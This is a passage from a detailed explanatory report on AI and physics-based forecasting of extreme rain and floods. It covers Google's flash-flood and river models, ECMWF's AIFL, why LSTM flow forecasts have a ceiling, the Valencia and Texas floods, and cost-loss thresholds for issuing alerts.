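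In Africa, the best forecasting model depends on the region. *Suitable Measures* compares GraphCast, GenCast and the network behind WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physics-based model after calibrating them all. The AI models were consistently better in wet regions, but the physics-based model was better in dry highlands, where its finer grid represents the effect of mountains more accurately. A country with both wet regions and dry highlands, such as Ethiopia, might need both AI and physics-based models.

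An AI model can also supply the large-scale weather to a physics-based regional model, which then calculates the local rain. Messori and colleagues describe a test of this method on the July 2023 floods in northern China. When the regional model, WRF, took its surrounding weather from the AI model Pangu-Weather, forecasts of areas with 400 mm of rain remained useful 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when WRF used NOAA's physics-based model. The test covered only one event.

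None of these tests shows how an AI model performs with heavier rain than any in its training data. *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?* (Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to test this. The researchers train one network on a 4-kilometre climate simulation of western Europe and another on the same data with the heaviest rain masked. They then compare each network's return levels (the amounts of rain expected once in a given number of years) with those in the full simulation. If rainfall in the second network's rarest storms stops near the masked level, that would be strong evidence that such models cannot extrapolate to heavier rain. The conference abstract reports no results.

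### Radar forecasts for the next few hours

Forecasts for the next few hours, called nowcasts, use weather radar, which sends out pulses and measures the echoes from raindrops to map rain in detail every few minutes. The simplest nowcast assumes that the rain will keep moving in the same direction. This works for an hour or so but cannot predict that a storm will grow, weaken or stay in place while new cells form behind it.

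Neural networks can learn these changes from sequences of past radar images. In March 2026, Asia Business Daily's *Accurate Forecasting of Heavy Downpours Using Only Radar Images* reported on such a model from Seoul National University that uses only radar images. Messori and colleagues reviewed heavy-rain cases in Taiwan in which an AI nowcast did better than a rapidly updating physics-based model.

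Nowcasting has an advantage over a five-day forecast in an unprecedented storm because the extreme rain may already be in the input. The nowcast may then only have to predict how the storm moves, whereas the five-day forecast must also predict its formation. But a network trained without such rain could still weaken it, as the FourCastNet models did with strong cyclones already in their starting state. Tests should therefore evaluate nowcasts separately for storms that are already intense and storms that have yet to form.

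Nowcasts give more detail than longer-range forecasts, but rarely more than a few hours' notice. Google Research cites an estimate that 12 hours' notice can reduce flash-flood damage by 60%. Many poorer countries also lack the radars that nowcasts need. Where both kinds of forecast exist, a service can use the longer-range one to call in staff and alert campsites and hospitals, and the nowcast to decide which valley to evacuate.

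### Google's flash-flood forecasts

Google's urban flash-flood model is designed to give earlier warning without radar. It combines satellite and gauge-based rainfall data, forecasts from HRES and Google DeepMind's AI model, and fixed information about each place, such as slope, soil and building density. It then estimates whether a flash flood is likely within 24 hours in each 20-by-20-kilometre square.

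River models can learn from gauges, but most city streets have none. Google therefore took its examples of past floods from the news. Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen (2026), in *Introducing Groundsource*, present the resulting dataset of 2.6 million records. ITU's *Disaster risk knowledge*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, explains how Google made it:

1. Software extracts the main text of news reports in 80 languages and translates it into English.
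2. Gemini, Google's language model, separates reports of real floods from articles about warnings, policy or future risks.
3. It works out the date. If an article says "last Tuesday", Gemini counts back from the day of publication.
4. It identifies the place, down to a neighbourhood or street where possible.

Using Gemini to extract flash floods from news reports produces labels for many places that had none, but also some errors. In manual checks, 18% of the extracted events were unusable, according to alphasignalai's *Google turns news reports into data with Gemini to predict flash floods*.

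Google has published the model's precision and recall only as maps of countries, with a colour scale that stops at 50%. Precision is the share of alerts that match a flood in Groundsource, and recall is the share of floods in a separate international disaster database that had an alert. That database emphasises major events, so recall for smaller floods is largely unmeasured. Google estimated by the same method that the US National Weather Service's flash-flood warnings had a recall of 22% and a precision of 44%. It says its own model achieves similar results in many of the countries that floods affect most often.

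That comparison shows how hard the problem is, but it doesn't reliably show which warnings are more useful. Google converted the official warnings to its own 20-kilometre squares and 24-hour periods. The National Weather Service can warn a much smaller area as a storm develops, and the converted warnings don't reflect that advantage.

Unreported floods make the measured precision too low, because correct alerts for them count as false alarms. If the model issues 100 alerts, and 30 match floods in the news while another 20 match floods that no newspaper covered, the measured precision is 30% but the true precision is 50%. Google checked 100 alerts per continent by hand and found that many apparent false alarms were real floods, so the true precision is higher than the maps show. Google did not publish a corrected figure.

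The effect on recall is harder to check, because a review of the model's alerts cannot find a flood that both the model and the press missed. Missing reports may also teach the network that heavy rain in poorly covered districts did not cause floods, and it could then give too few alerts there. Google left countries with fewer than ten floods in the disaster database off its recall map, and says that a lack of data makes accuracy difficult to estimate in many African countries. A city there should keep its own record of floods for at least one rainy season before it relies on the alerts.

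A yes-or-no prediction may be an advantage when a flood is unprecedented, because the network only has to detect that the rain is more than enough to cause a flood, not predict a record depth of water. But the rainfall forecast it receives may be far too low, and a "yes" does not distinguish flooded underpasses from a disaster.

### Valencia and central Texas

The floods in Valencia in October 2024 and Texas in July 2025 show how much can go wrong after a forecast. Neither is evidence that an AI warning system failed, because people issued the official warnings in both. ECMWF's AI model was still experimental when Valencia flooded, and NOAA put its AI models into operation five months after the Texas floods.

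On 29 October 2024, floods killed more than 220 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. Forecasters had been predicting the storm system for days. Spain's meteorological agency, AEMET, raised its warning to red, the highest level, shortly after 7:30 a.m. The regional government did not send an alert to mobile phones until 8:11 p.m., when water had already filled the streets of many towns.

The forecast understated the peak. AEMET's red level for the area begins at 180 mm in 12 hours, and the town of Turís received about 770 mm in a day. But the warning was already at its highest level, and the main failure was the delay of more than 12 hours in telling people to protect themselves. Some of the worst-hit towns, including Paiporta, had little rain. The water came down a ravine from the hills, so residents could not judge the danger from the sky, and a rainfall forecast for Paiporta alone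 would have missed it.

On the afternoon of 3 July 2025, the National Weather Service issued a flood watch for central Texas, forecasting about 130 to 180 mm (5 to 7 inches) of rain in isolated places. More than 250 mm fell in parts of the region. The service issued a flash-flood warning for Kerr County at 1:14 a.m. the next day and declared a flash-flood emergency, its most severe alert, at 4:03 a.m. The floods killed more than 130 people, many of them at camps and homes along the Guadalupe River.

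The watch covered the right area but did not indicate how extreme the rain would be or which valley it would hit. A better forecast the previous afternoon could have given the camps time to move children in daylight. The first warning still came hours before the worst flooding in many places, but people were asleep, and the county had no sirens along the river to wake them.

Running AI models on these two storms now could show whether the models would have forecast the rain better, but not whether anyone would have received a warning sooner. Google's flash-flood model would probably not have covered the Texas camps, because it is limited to areas with more than 100 people per square kilometre and Kerr County has fewer than 20.

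## Testing forecasts of river floods

River floods are easier to forecast than flash floods because a river collects rain from its whole basin. Even if a forecast puts a storm over the wrong valley, the rain may still fall in the right basin, and the water can take days to reach a town downstream. In most tests, neural networks predict river flow better than conventional models, even when researchers leave large floods out of the training data. But the most common type of network cannot forecast a flow above a certain maximum, however much rain falls. The evidence on rare floods is also much weaker when networks use weather forecasts instead of measured weather.

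### How a network turns rain into river flow

Many conventional river models, called conceptual models, treat a basin as a set of connected stores, such as snow, soil and groundwater. Hydrologists adjust the rates at which water moves from one store to the next until the model reproduces past flow.

Most AI river models are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads the weather one day at a time and carries information forward in a set of numbers called memory cells. A river model needs a memory because January's snow can become April's flood, and because more rain runs off when the ground is already wet. Each day, the network receives the basin's average rainfall, temperature and other weather, along with fixed features such as its area, slope and soil type. It then updates each cell:

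*c*(*t*) = *f* × *c*(*t* − 1) + *i* × *g*

*h*(*t*) = *o* × tanh(*c*(*t*))

Here *c* is the content of the cell and *h* is its output. The new information *g* lies between −1 and 1. The "gates" *f*, *i* and *o* lie between 0 and 1, and the network recalculates them every day from its inputs and the previous day's outputs. The forget gate *f* sets how much of the old content the cell keeps. At 0.99, about 40% remains after 90 days, which would suit tracking snow, while at 0.5 less than 1% remains after a week. The input gate *i* sets how much new information enters the cell, and the output gate *o* sets how much of the content affects the day's flow.

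A last layer combines the outputs of all the cells into the flow *q*, using weights *w* and a bias *b* that stay fixed after training:

*q*(*t*) = *b* + *w*₁*h*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*h*₂(*t*) + …

Hydrologists usually express *q* as a depth of water over the whole basin, in millimetres per day, so that one network can be used for basins of very different sizes. One millimetre per day from a basin of 100 square kilometres is about 1.2 cubic metres per second.

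### Why the forecast flow has a ceiling

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, and the output gate can only shrink it. Each output *h* therefore lies between −1 and 1 too, and the flow can never exceed the bias plus the sum of the weights with their signs ignored:

*q* < *b* + |*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …

Suppose a network has three cells with weights of 20, 15 and −5 mm/day, and a bias of 2 mm/day. The third cell fills in the negative direction, so its negative weight adds to the flow. The highest flow the network can forecast is therefore 2 + 20 + 15 + 5 = 42 mm/day. The table shows the forecast as heavy rain fills the cells, with the output gates fully open.

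| Size of each cell's content | Forecast flow |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.5 mm/day |
| 1 | 32.5 mm/day |
| 2 | 40.6 mm/day |
| 4 | Just under 42 mm/day |

Doubling the content from 0.5 to 1 adds 12 mm/day, but doubling it from 2 to 4 adds only 1.4 mm/day. This network cannot forecast a flood of 60 mm/day.

The same ceiling applies to every basin the network covers. It would make no difference on a large lowland river whose worst flood was 10 mm/day, but it could cause the network to underpredict a disastrous flood in a steep, wet mountain basin.

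### Extreme storms over Swiss rivers

A real network's ceiling can be far below floods in its training data. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained LSTMs on 196 Swiss basins and calculated an average ceiling of 73 mm/day. The training data included a flood of 183 mm/day, but only 66 days, about 0.01% of the total, exceeded 73 mm/day.

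The researchers then tested the networks on storms more extreme than most in the record. They took 201 very wet days in 25 basins and replaced the rain with amounts that the Swiss weather service estimates for return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years. For comparison, they used a hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conceptual model that calculates the flow. The table shows the increase from a 50-year to a 300-year storm lasting one day.

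| Events | Rain | LSTM flow | Hybrid flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three with the highest flow | +39% | +6% | +51% |
| The one with the highest flow in each of the 25 basins | +43% | +25% | +48% |

The highest flow the LSTMs predicted was 60 mm/day, after 304 mm of rain in one day. Even 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days, far more than is realistic in Switzerland, did not raise their prediction above this.

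The forecasts stayed below the 73 mm/day ceiling because the gates also limit the flow. In one-day storms, many memory cells were not yet full, but the input gate blocked most of the additional rain. More cells filled up in three-day storms. Removing only the last step's limit would therefore probably not solve the problem.

Larger networks and more varied training data helped, though not enough to reach the largest floods in the training data:

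| Network | Ceiling | Highest flow in the storm tests | Highest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 cells, Swiss basins | 73 mm/day | 60 mm/day | 183 mm/day |
| 256 cells, Swiss basins | 120 mm/day | 75 mm/day | 183 mm/day |
| 256 cells, Swiss and US basins | 194 mm/day | 110 mm/day | 299 mm/day |

The hybrid model's predictions for the invented storms were more plausible than the LSTMs', but the experiment cannot show that they were right because there are no measured flows to compare them with. The hybrid's predicted flow rises almost in proportion to the rain because of the way its simulated water stores drain. Hydrologists usually expect a steeper rise, since more of the rain runs off once the ground is saturated, so the hybrid's predictions may also be too low. With the real rainfall on the 201 wet days, the LSTMs had a smaller typical error than the hybrid, 1.08 mm/day compared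 with 1.22.

The most serious consequence for a warning service is that a 50-year storm and a 300-year storm can produce nearly the same forecast. The network may still forecast a severe flood, but it is little help in predicting whether the water will go over a levee. A developer can check for this by calculating the ceiling from the last layer's weights and comparing it with the largest flood on record at each gauge. Because the Swiss networks levelled off below their ceiling, the developer should also feed in extreme rainfall and see where the forecast stops rising.

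### Leaving large floods out of the training data

Tests on real floods are more favourable to LSTMs. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 498 US basins, using only years in which the river stayed at or below its 5-year flood level, and tested them on years with larger floods. One version of the LSTM had to conserve mass, meaning it had to account for all the water that entered the basin.

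The researchers compared the networks with two conventional models, the conceptual Sacramento model and the US National Water Model, which represents the physical processes in more detail. The table gives the median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) across the basins. NSE is a common score for river models. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the river's average flow.

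| Model | NSE in years with a large flood | Bias in the highest 2% of flows |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.81 | −17% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.77 | −24% |
| National Water Model | 0.67 | −20% |
| Sacramento model | 0.66 | −31% |

The LSTM also had the smallest average error at the flood peak, except for floods with return periods of 25 to 100 years, where the National Water Model was slightly better. That model had an advantage because NOAA had fitted it to several years of data without leaving out the large floods. The LSTM again had the smallest average error for floods beyond the 100-year level, but there were only 84 such cases.

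Requiring the LSTM to conserve mass made its predictions worse, although Frame and colleagues had expected it to help with unusually heavy rain. Errors in the rainfall data may explain this. If rain gauges regularly miss part of the heaviest rain, an ordinary LSTM can learn to predict more flow than the measured rain would allow, which a model that conserves mass cannot do.

*Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on 531 US basins and added a hybrid model. Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for a conceptual model fitted to each basin separately. The LSTM was slightly better at forecasting the peaks of floods up to the 25-year level. For larger floods, the differences between the LSTM and the hybrid were no larger than those from retraining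 the same model with different random starting weights.

None of the models forecast the rarest floods well. For floods above the 50-year level, the typical error was close to 60%. An underestimate of that size would mean forecasting 200 cubic metres per second for a flood that reached 500.

The models failed for different reasons. The LSTM could not forecast more than 83.9 mm/day, and its highest forecast was 78.9. In a wet part of the Pacific Northwest where it did worse than the hybrid, seven of the ten basins with the largest errors had floods above that limit. The hybrid did worse in the dry central United States, probably because its conceptual part has no fast route for rain that runs straight off the surface. In two Oregon floods, the river carried more water than the data recorded as rain. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suggest that either the rainfall data were too low or the model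 failed to represent melting snow.

These results are compatible with the Swiss ones. A ceiling affects only the few basins with extremely high flows for their size, while the US tests average the error over hundreds of basins. The US tests are also easier than they seem, because the researchers removed floods from the training data that were large relative to each basin's own history. An ordinary flood in a wet basin can carry more water per square kilometre than a 100-year flood in a dry one, so translocation may explain part of the LSTM's success.

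The models also received past weather data instead of forecasts, so the tests leave out forecast error, one of the largest sources of error in a real warning. The errors at flood peaks cover only floods that occurred, not false alarms.

### Training on many basins

*Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* (2024) describes training an LSTM on a single river as a common mistake. One river's record rarely contains enough large floods to learn from. The 531 basins that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues used have 18,054 years of data between them. That should include about 180 floods of the 100-year size, although many will have come from the same storms.

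The fixed features make it possible to combine these data because they let one network respond differently to the same rain in a steep, rocky basin and a flat, sandy one, and apply what it learned from one steep basin to another. By contrast, hydrologists usually fit conceptual models to one basin at a time. A city that commissions its own AI flood model should therefore ask whether the developer trained it on other rivers first.

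### Google's river forecasts

Only a few per cent of the world's river basins have gauges, and poorer countries tend to have the least public data. In 2024, Google tested how well the first version of its global river model worked for rivers without gauges. The researchers divided 5,680 gauges into ten groups and made forecasts for each group with a model trained on the other nine, using different years for training and testing.

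The researchers compared the results with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), the European Union's worldwide flood forecasting system, which ECMWF runs using a conventional river model. A flood counted as a hit if the modelled and measured flows crossed their respective thresholds within two days of each other. They combined precision *P* and recall *R* into the F1 score, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are high.

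| Return period of the flood | Gauges where Google's model was better | Gauges where it was at least as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 64% | 65% |
| 2 years | 70% | 73% |
| 5 years | 60% | 73% |
| 10 years | 49% | 76% |

These figures are for the current day's flow. Google's model had higher average precision and recall than GloFAS at all four return periods. Its precision for 5-year floods was about the same as GloFAS's for 1-year floods, and its recall was higher. For floods up to the 5-year level, its forecasts five days ahead were at least about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the current day. If anything, the test favoured GloFAS, because its developers had already fitted it to some of the gauges.

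Google's model outperforms GloFAS, but its forecasts are not necessarily reliable. For 5-year floods, its average F1 score ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the southwest Pacific, while GloFAS's average ranged from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.21 would mean that the model had missed about four in five floods and that about four in five of its alerts were false.

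The main results also stop at 10-year floods, so they do not show how the model handles unprecedented ones. Because the researchers grouped the gauges at random, some test gauges probably had training gauges nearby on the same river. Google's separate tests, which withheld whole continents and climate zones, are more relevant to a country with no gauges.

Google has since replaced this model. It first added forecasts from Google DeepMind's weather model to the inputs, according to Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*. It then changed the design of the network, and Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience* reports that Flood Hub now uses the new version.

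The old version used one LSTM for past weather and another for the forecast period. Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* that the handover between the two could cause a sudden jump in the forecast flow. The first few days of the forecast could then reflect the second network adjusting after the handover rather than the weather. In version 2, two stacked LSTMs run through the past and the forecast period without a break. The new design can also still work when one of its weather sources is missing.

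Cohen and colleagues tested version 2 on 1,223 basins. Compared with the old version's same-day estimate, it extended the reliable forecast, as judged by NSE, by six days in basins with gauges but only one day in basins without them. Places with no river data, which often most need a free global forecast, therefore benefit much less from the upgrade.

Version 2 forecasts a probability distribution for the flow, and this distribution can extend above the highest average the network can give. But the network calculates the distribution from the same kind of bounded memory outputs, so the average probably still has a ceiling. Developers can now check whether it does, because Google released the code on 3 June 2026, according to Open Source For You's *Google Open-Sourced Hydrology For AI-based Flood Forecasting* (2026).

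ECMWF researchers compared Google's published forecasts with those of their own AI river model, AIFL, at 1,218 gauges from 2021 to 2024 (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026, *AIFL*). Google's model was better at 57% of the gauges, with a median NSE of 0.62 compared with 0.52, but AIFL was better at 55% of the gauges on basins smaller than 1,000 square kilometres. It is reassuring that a competitor's test favoured Google, although some of the ECMWF researchers had also worked on Google's 2024 test. The comparison used the older Google model and scored everyday flow, so it does not test version 2 or forecasts of rare floods.

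### From past weather to weather forecasts

AIFL (Artificial Intelligence for Floods) is an LSTM that ECMWF designed for daily forecasting. Developers usually train river models on reconstructed past weather because it covers several decades. In daily use, the models run on weather forecasts instead, which have different errors. If the forecasts are regularly too wet over a basin, a model trained on reconstructed weather will forecast too much flow there.

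Taccari and colleagues measured how much the rainfall in ECMWF's one-day forecasts differed from the rainfall in ERA5-Land, a more detailed version of ERA5 for land. In the typical basin, the difference was 4.5% of the average rainfall on a wet day. It was more than 11.9% in the worst tenth of basins and reached 64% in one. The largest differences were in Africa and South America.

To correct for this, the researchers first trained AIFL on ERA5-Land data from 1980 to 2019 for 18,588 basins, then fine-tuned it on ECMWF's one-day forecasts from 2016 to 2019 for the 2,010 basins with suitable records. The table shows the average scores on forecasts from 2021 to 2024. The Kling–Gupta efficiency combines errors in timing, average flow and variability, and a perfect forecast scores 1.

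| Average across 2,003 basins | Trained on past weather only | Fine-tuned on forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Kling–Gupta efficiency | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| NSE | −11.40 | −3.26 |

Fine-tuning helped mainly in basins where the first network had done very badly. One was the Hokitika River in New Zealand, where the weather forecasts were too wet and the network had consistently predicted too much water. In the typical basin, fine-tuning made almost no difference. The Kling–Gupta score fell by more than 0.1 in 23% of basins and rose by more than that in 18%. A service should therefore compare both versions on its own river before choosing one.

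Google trains version 2 of its model on ERA5-Land for the years before its weather forecast archives begin, assuming that ERA5-Land is similar enough to the forecasts. AIFL's rainfall comparison suggests that this assumption is weakest in Africa and South America.

Better training cannot make up for a poor weather forecast. AIFL's median Kling–Gupta score fell from 0.66 with one-day weather forecasts to 0.22 with ten-day forecasts. Beyond five days, its median NSE was below zero, so in the typical basin it did worse than always forecasting the average flow. Most of the loss came from poor timing, since the average and variability of the forecast flows stayed about right.

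### How many floods AIFL detected

The AIFL model scored well on everyday flow but not on rare floods. Taccari and colleagues counted floods in two ways. The first used separate thresholds for the model and the gauge, each based on its own history, which corrects for a model that always underestimates flow. The second applied the gauge's threshold to both. All the results use one-day weather forecasts.

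| Return period | Detected, separate thresholds | False alarm ratio | Detected, gauge threshold | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 39% | 15% | 50% | 58% |
| 5 years | 14% | 14% | 35% | 63% |
| 10 years | 0% | 0% | 25% | 71% |
| 20 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| 50 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports "zero false alarms across all return periods up to 50 years", but the table shows false alarms for the smaller floods. For the larger ones, a false alarm ratio of zero means little when the detection rate is also zero, because a system that never issues an alert has no false alarms.

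The figures cannot be simple totals for all basins, because a false alarm ratio of 88% means that some alerts were correct, which is impossible if the model detected nothing. They may be medians, in which case AIFL did detect some rare floods. According to the paper's conclusion, it identified about a third of 50-year floods, which does not match the table. The test also counted a forecast that was one day early as both a miss and a false alarm. Google's 2024 test allowed an error of two days, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

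A Belgian flood shows how much the choice of threshold matters. In January 2024, Storm Henk raised the river at Straimont to about 57 cubic metres per second. AIFL forecast a clear flood six days ahead, but its forecast a day earlier had missed the peak because the weather forecast had too little rain. ECMWF's summary calls this a 1-in-20-year event, but by the gauge's history it was roughly a 5-year flood. AIFL's flows at Straimont tend to be too low, so its 20-year threshold is about 30% below the gauge's. AIFL also forecast about 70 cubic metres per second for the day after the peak, when the river carried only 53, which was a false alarm for a 20-year flood by the model's thresholds.

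### Dams, changed rivers and missing gauges

A river can behave differently than it did in the training data even when the rainfall is similar. Google's network takes 92 fixed features of each basin as input, including reservoir volume, forest cover and urban area, which Cohen and colleagues assume do not change. If a fire burns the forest or a city paves over farmland, the network will keep using the old features until someone updates them.

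Floods below dams are harder to forecast because the flow depends on how full the reservoir is and what the operator decides to do. If a reservoir absorbed every flood in the training data, the network would learn that heavy rain upstream causes little flow downstream. In a larger storm, the reservoir could fill and pass the rest of the water on while the forecast stayed low. Scores on past floods would not reveal this weakness. AIFL and many similar models also average the weather and features over the whole basin, so they cannot represent where a dam is or how water moves through it. The US tests that withheld large floods provide little evidence about dams because they used basins with largely natural flow.

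Changes to the channel affect the measurements as well as the forecast. Most gauges record the water level, and hydrologists convert it to flow using a curve fitted to earlier measurements. In a record flood, the level can be higher than any of those measurements, so the flow data used to train the network may be wrong. The curve is also used to convert the forecast flow back into a level. If sediment has raised the riverbed by half a metre since the last survey, even a perfect flow forecast could put the water level about half a metre too low.

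Fewer gauges now provide public data for checking flood forecasts. AIFL's developers started with 22,371 gauges and kept 18,588 after removing duplicates and poor records, but only 2,003 had continuous data for 2021 to 2024. Many public collections end in 2018 or 2019. The gauges with recent data are mostly on larger rivers, so recent tests provide less evidence about the small basins where water rises fastest.

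Where there is no gauge, the basin's features give a rough idea of how far to trust the forecast. In 2024, Google used these features to predict whether its model would score above or below average at a given location, and was correct about 73% of the time. The most useful features were the basin's size, its elevation and how much water evaporates there. Like most river models, Google's tends to do worse in dry basins, where the river is low for months and then rises suddenly. A service that depends on forecasts for such a river could install a temporary gauge. Even a few seasons of measurements would show whether the forecasts have the right timing and average flow, but would probably not include a rare flood.

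## Setting the threshold for an alert

A warning service has to decide how likely an event must be before it sends an alert. The best threshold depends on the cost of acting and the damage that acting prevents, and for severe weather it can be as low as 1%. At such low probabilities, a small error in the forecast can change the decision. Forecasters can rarely detect these errors from past data, which contain few of the most important events.

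### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protecting a town from a flood costs *C*, whether or not the flood comes, and prevents damage of *L* if it does. If the probability of a flood is *p*, acting costs *C*, and not acting costs *pL* on average. The town should therefore act when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

If acting costs 1 and the avoidable loss, *L*, is 20, the user should act when the probability of the event exceeds 5%. *L* includes only damage that the action can prevent. If sandbags would prevent only half of that loss, *L* falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 10%.

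*GenCast* (2023), the paper on Google DeepMind's AI ensemble, gives cost-loss ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather. A deterministic forecast suits few users in this range because it gives everyone the same yes or no. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares an AI ensemble with Aardvark, a deterministic AI model. One day ahead, Aardvark's forecasts were worth using only for ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble's were worth using between 0.01 and 0.89. For strong winds, defined as the top tenth for each place, Aardvark's range shrank to 0.08–0.28 and the ensemble's to 0.04–0.25, and neither system's forecasts had any value from day 7. Such winds are far more common than record winds.

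Users with the lowest ratios are the hardest to serve. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that the models tested provided little or no value for rain and wind at ratios below 0.01.

Which model is better can also depend on the ratio. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* compares single forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based model, HRES, and its AI model for cities exposed to natural hazards. In some southern European cities, HRES was better when protection was cheap relative to the loss, because it caught more events. The AI model was better when protection cost more, because it raised fewer false alarms.

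The rule minimises average expense over many decisions, but a town that a single flood would bankrupt may reasonably act at a lower probability than the rule gives. Stephenson (2025) examines forecasts from this point of view in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*.

### When the probability is wrong

*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) points out that this rule holds only if the forecast probabilities are reliable. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 8%, but the model gives 4%. A town with a 5% threshold does nothing. Over 1,000 such days, it can expect 80 floods at a loss of 20 each, or 1,600 in total. Acting every day would have cost 1 per day, or 1,000 in total.

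If the town knows the size of the error, it can adjust its threshold instead of correcting the forecast. WeatherNext 2's occurrence ratio of 0.68 for the deepest heat records would lower a 5% threshold to 3.4%, and the IFS ensemble's ratio of 8.31 would raise it to about 42%. But both ratios are based on too few cases to use in practice.

*Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* describes a more general method, which finds the threshold that would have saved a user the most in the past. It works for any forecasting system, calibrated or not. But if an event has never happened, every past alert for it was a false alarm, so a user following the method would never act.

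### Why most alerts for rare events are false

Suppose an event happens on 10 of 10,000 days, and a system detects 80% of the events but wrongly issues an alert on 1% of the other days. That gives 8 hits and about 100 false alarms, so only about 7% of the alerts are correct.

These alerts may still be worthwhile. The table compares them with a stricter threshold that gives 5 hits and 10 false alarms. Acting on an alert costs 1, and the last two columns show the total expense for two sizes of avoidable loss.

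| Policy | Hits | False alarms | Expense, loss of 20 | Expense, loss of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 200 | 500 |
| Strict threshold | 5 | 10 | 115 | 265 |
| Loose threshold | 8 | 100 | 148 | 208 |
| Perfect forecast | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With a loss of 20, both thresholds are better than never acting, but the strict one is cheaper. The loose threshold adds 93 alerts, of which only 3 come true, or about 3%. This is below the 5% at which acting becomes worthwhile. With a loss of 50, acting is worthwhile above 2%, so the extra alerts are worth having. A service should therefore judge a threshold by how often its least certain alerts come true, not by the share of all alerts that do.

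Researchers often report the relative economic value, which is the saving as a share of what a perfect forecast would save. With a loss of 20, the loose threshold saves 52 of a possible 190, or 27%, and the strict one saves 85, or 45%.

### Events too rare for the ensemble

An ensemble of 50 forecasts cannot give a probability between 0 and 2%. If an event has a true probability of 1% and the forecasts are independent, the chance that none of them predicts it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. A town with a cost-loss ratio of 0.005 should act when the probability is 1%, but most of the time the ensemble would give a probability of zero.

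Chance also affects more likely events. A forecast exceeds a 5% threshold only if at least 3 of the 50 ensemble members contain the event. If the event's true probability is 8%, fewer than 3 members will contain it about 23% of the time. Very large ensembles would reduce this problem, but they can't correct a model that cannot produce the event at all, such as FourCastNet after training without strong cyclones.

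Another option is to give more weight to the most extreme forecasts. Collard, Gentine and Zheng (2025), in *Power Ensemble Aggregation for Improved Extreme Event AI Prediction*, tested this on heat. They gave each of 50 AI forecasts a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how unusually hot it was for the place and season, then combined the scores as

(average of *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and a higher *p* moves it towards the maximum. Suppose 5 of a day's 50 forecasts score 0.99 and the other 45 score 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.55, so the day ranks below one when all 50 forecasts score 0.6. With *p* = 20 the first day's result is 0.88 and the second's is still 0.6, so the day with a small chance of extreme heat ranks higher.

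In tests on 2015–2018, this method separated hot days from others better than the ensemble average did, and the improvement was greater for rarer heat. For the rarest heat and longest lead times tested, it also beat GraphCast. However, it was not compared with the share of ensemble forecasts above the threshold, which is how services usually calculate a probability. The method also produces a score rather than a probability, so a user cannot compare its output directly with *C*/*L*.

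### Correcting the probabilities

Statistical post-processing adjusts a forecast using the errors of past ones. A common version replaces the ensemble with a bell curve whose average is *a* + *b* × (ensemble average) and whose variance is *c* + *d* × (ensemble variance). The service chooses the four numbers that would have scored best on past forecasts. Ordinary days dominate that choice, so the method assumes that errors on extreme days follow the same pattern. This assumption may be wrong. The IFS ensemble forecast too few heat records before Wessel and colleagues applied their correction, and too many afterwards.

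Extreme value distributions use only the highest values. For a high threshold *u*, theory suggests that the chance of exceeding it by more than *y*, once it has been exceeded, is approximately

(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*),

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape of the tail. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes exp(−*y*/*σ*). Suppose *u* is 38 °C and *σ* is 1.5 °C.

| Shape *ξ* | Chance that a day above 38 °C also exceeds 43 °C |
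|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 5.6% |

If the shape parameter *ξ* is −0.2, the distribution gives zero probability to temperatures above 45.5 °C. The data may not be enough to determine *ξ*, since even 100 independent hot days leave a standard error of about 0.1. The method also assumes that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the data and, unless the user adds a trend, that the climate is stable.

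A service can also set its threshold relative to the model's own climate, which is the range of values the model normally forecasts for that place and season. One of the AIFL tests did this for floods. ECMWF's Extreme Forecast Index also uses the model's climate, comparing the whole ensemble with it. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) compares this index with a newer method, the crossing-point forecast, for daily rainfall. The two were similarly useful to most users, and for forecasts six days ahead, all the methods tested were about equally useful.

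This approach assumes that the model ranks events correctly even when it gets their size wrong. It fails if the model's output levels off, as it did in the Swiss river networks, because no threshold can then separate a severe flood from a far worse one.

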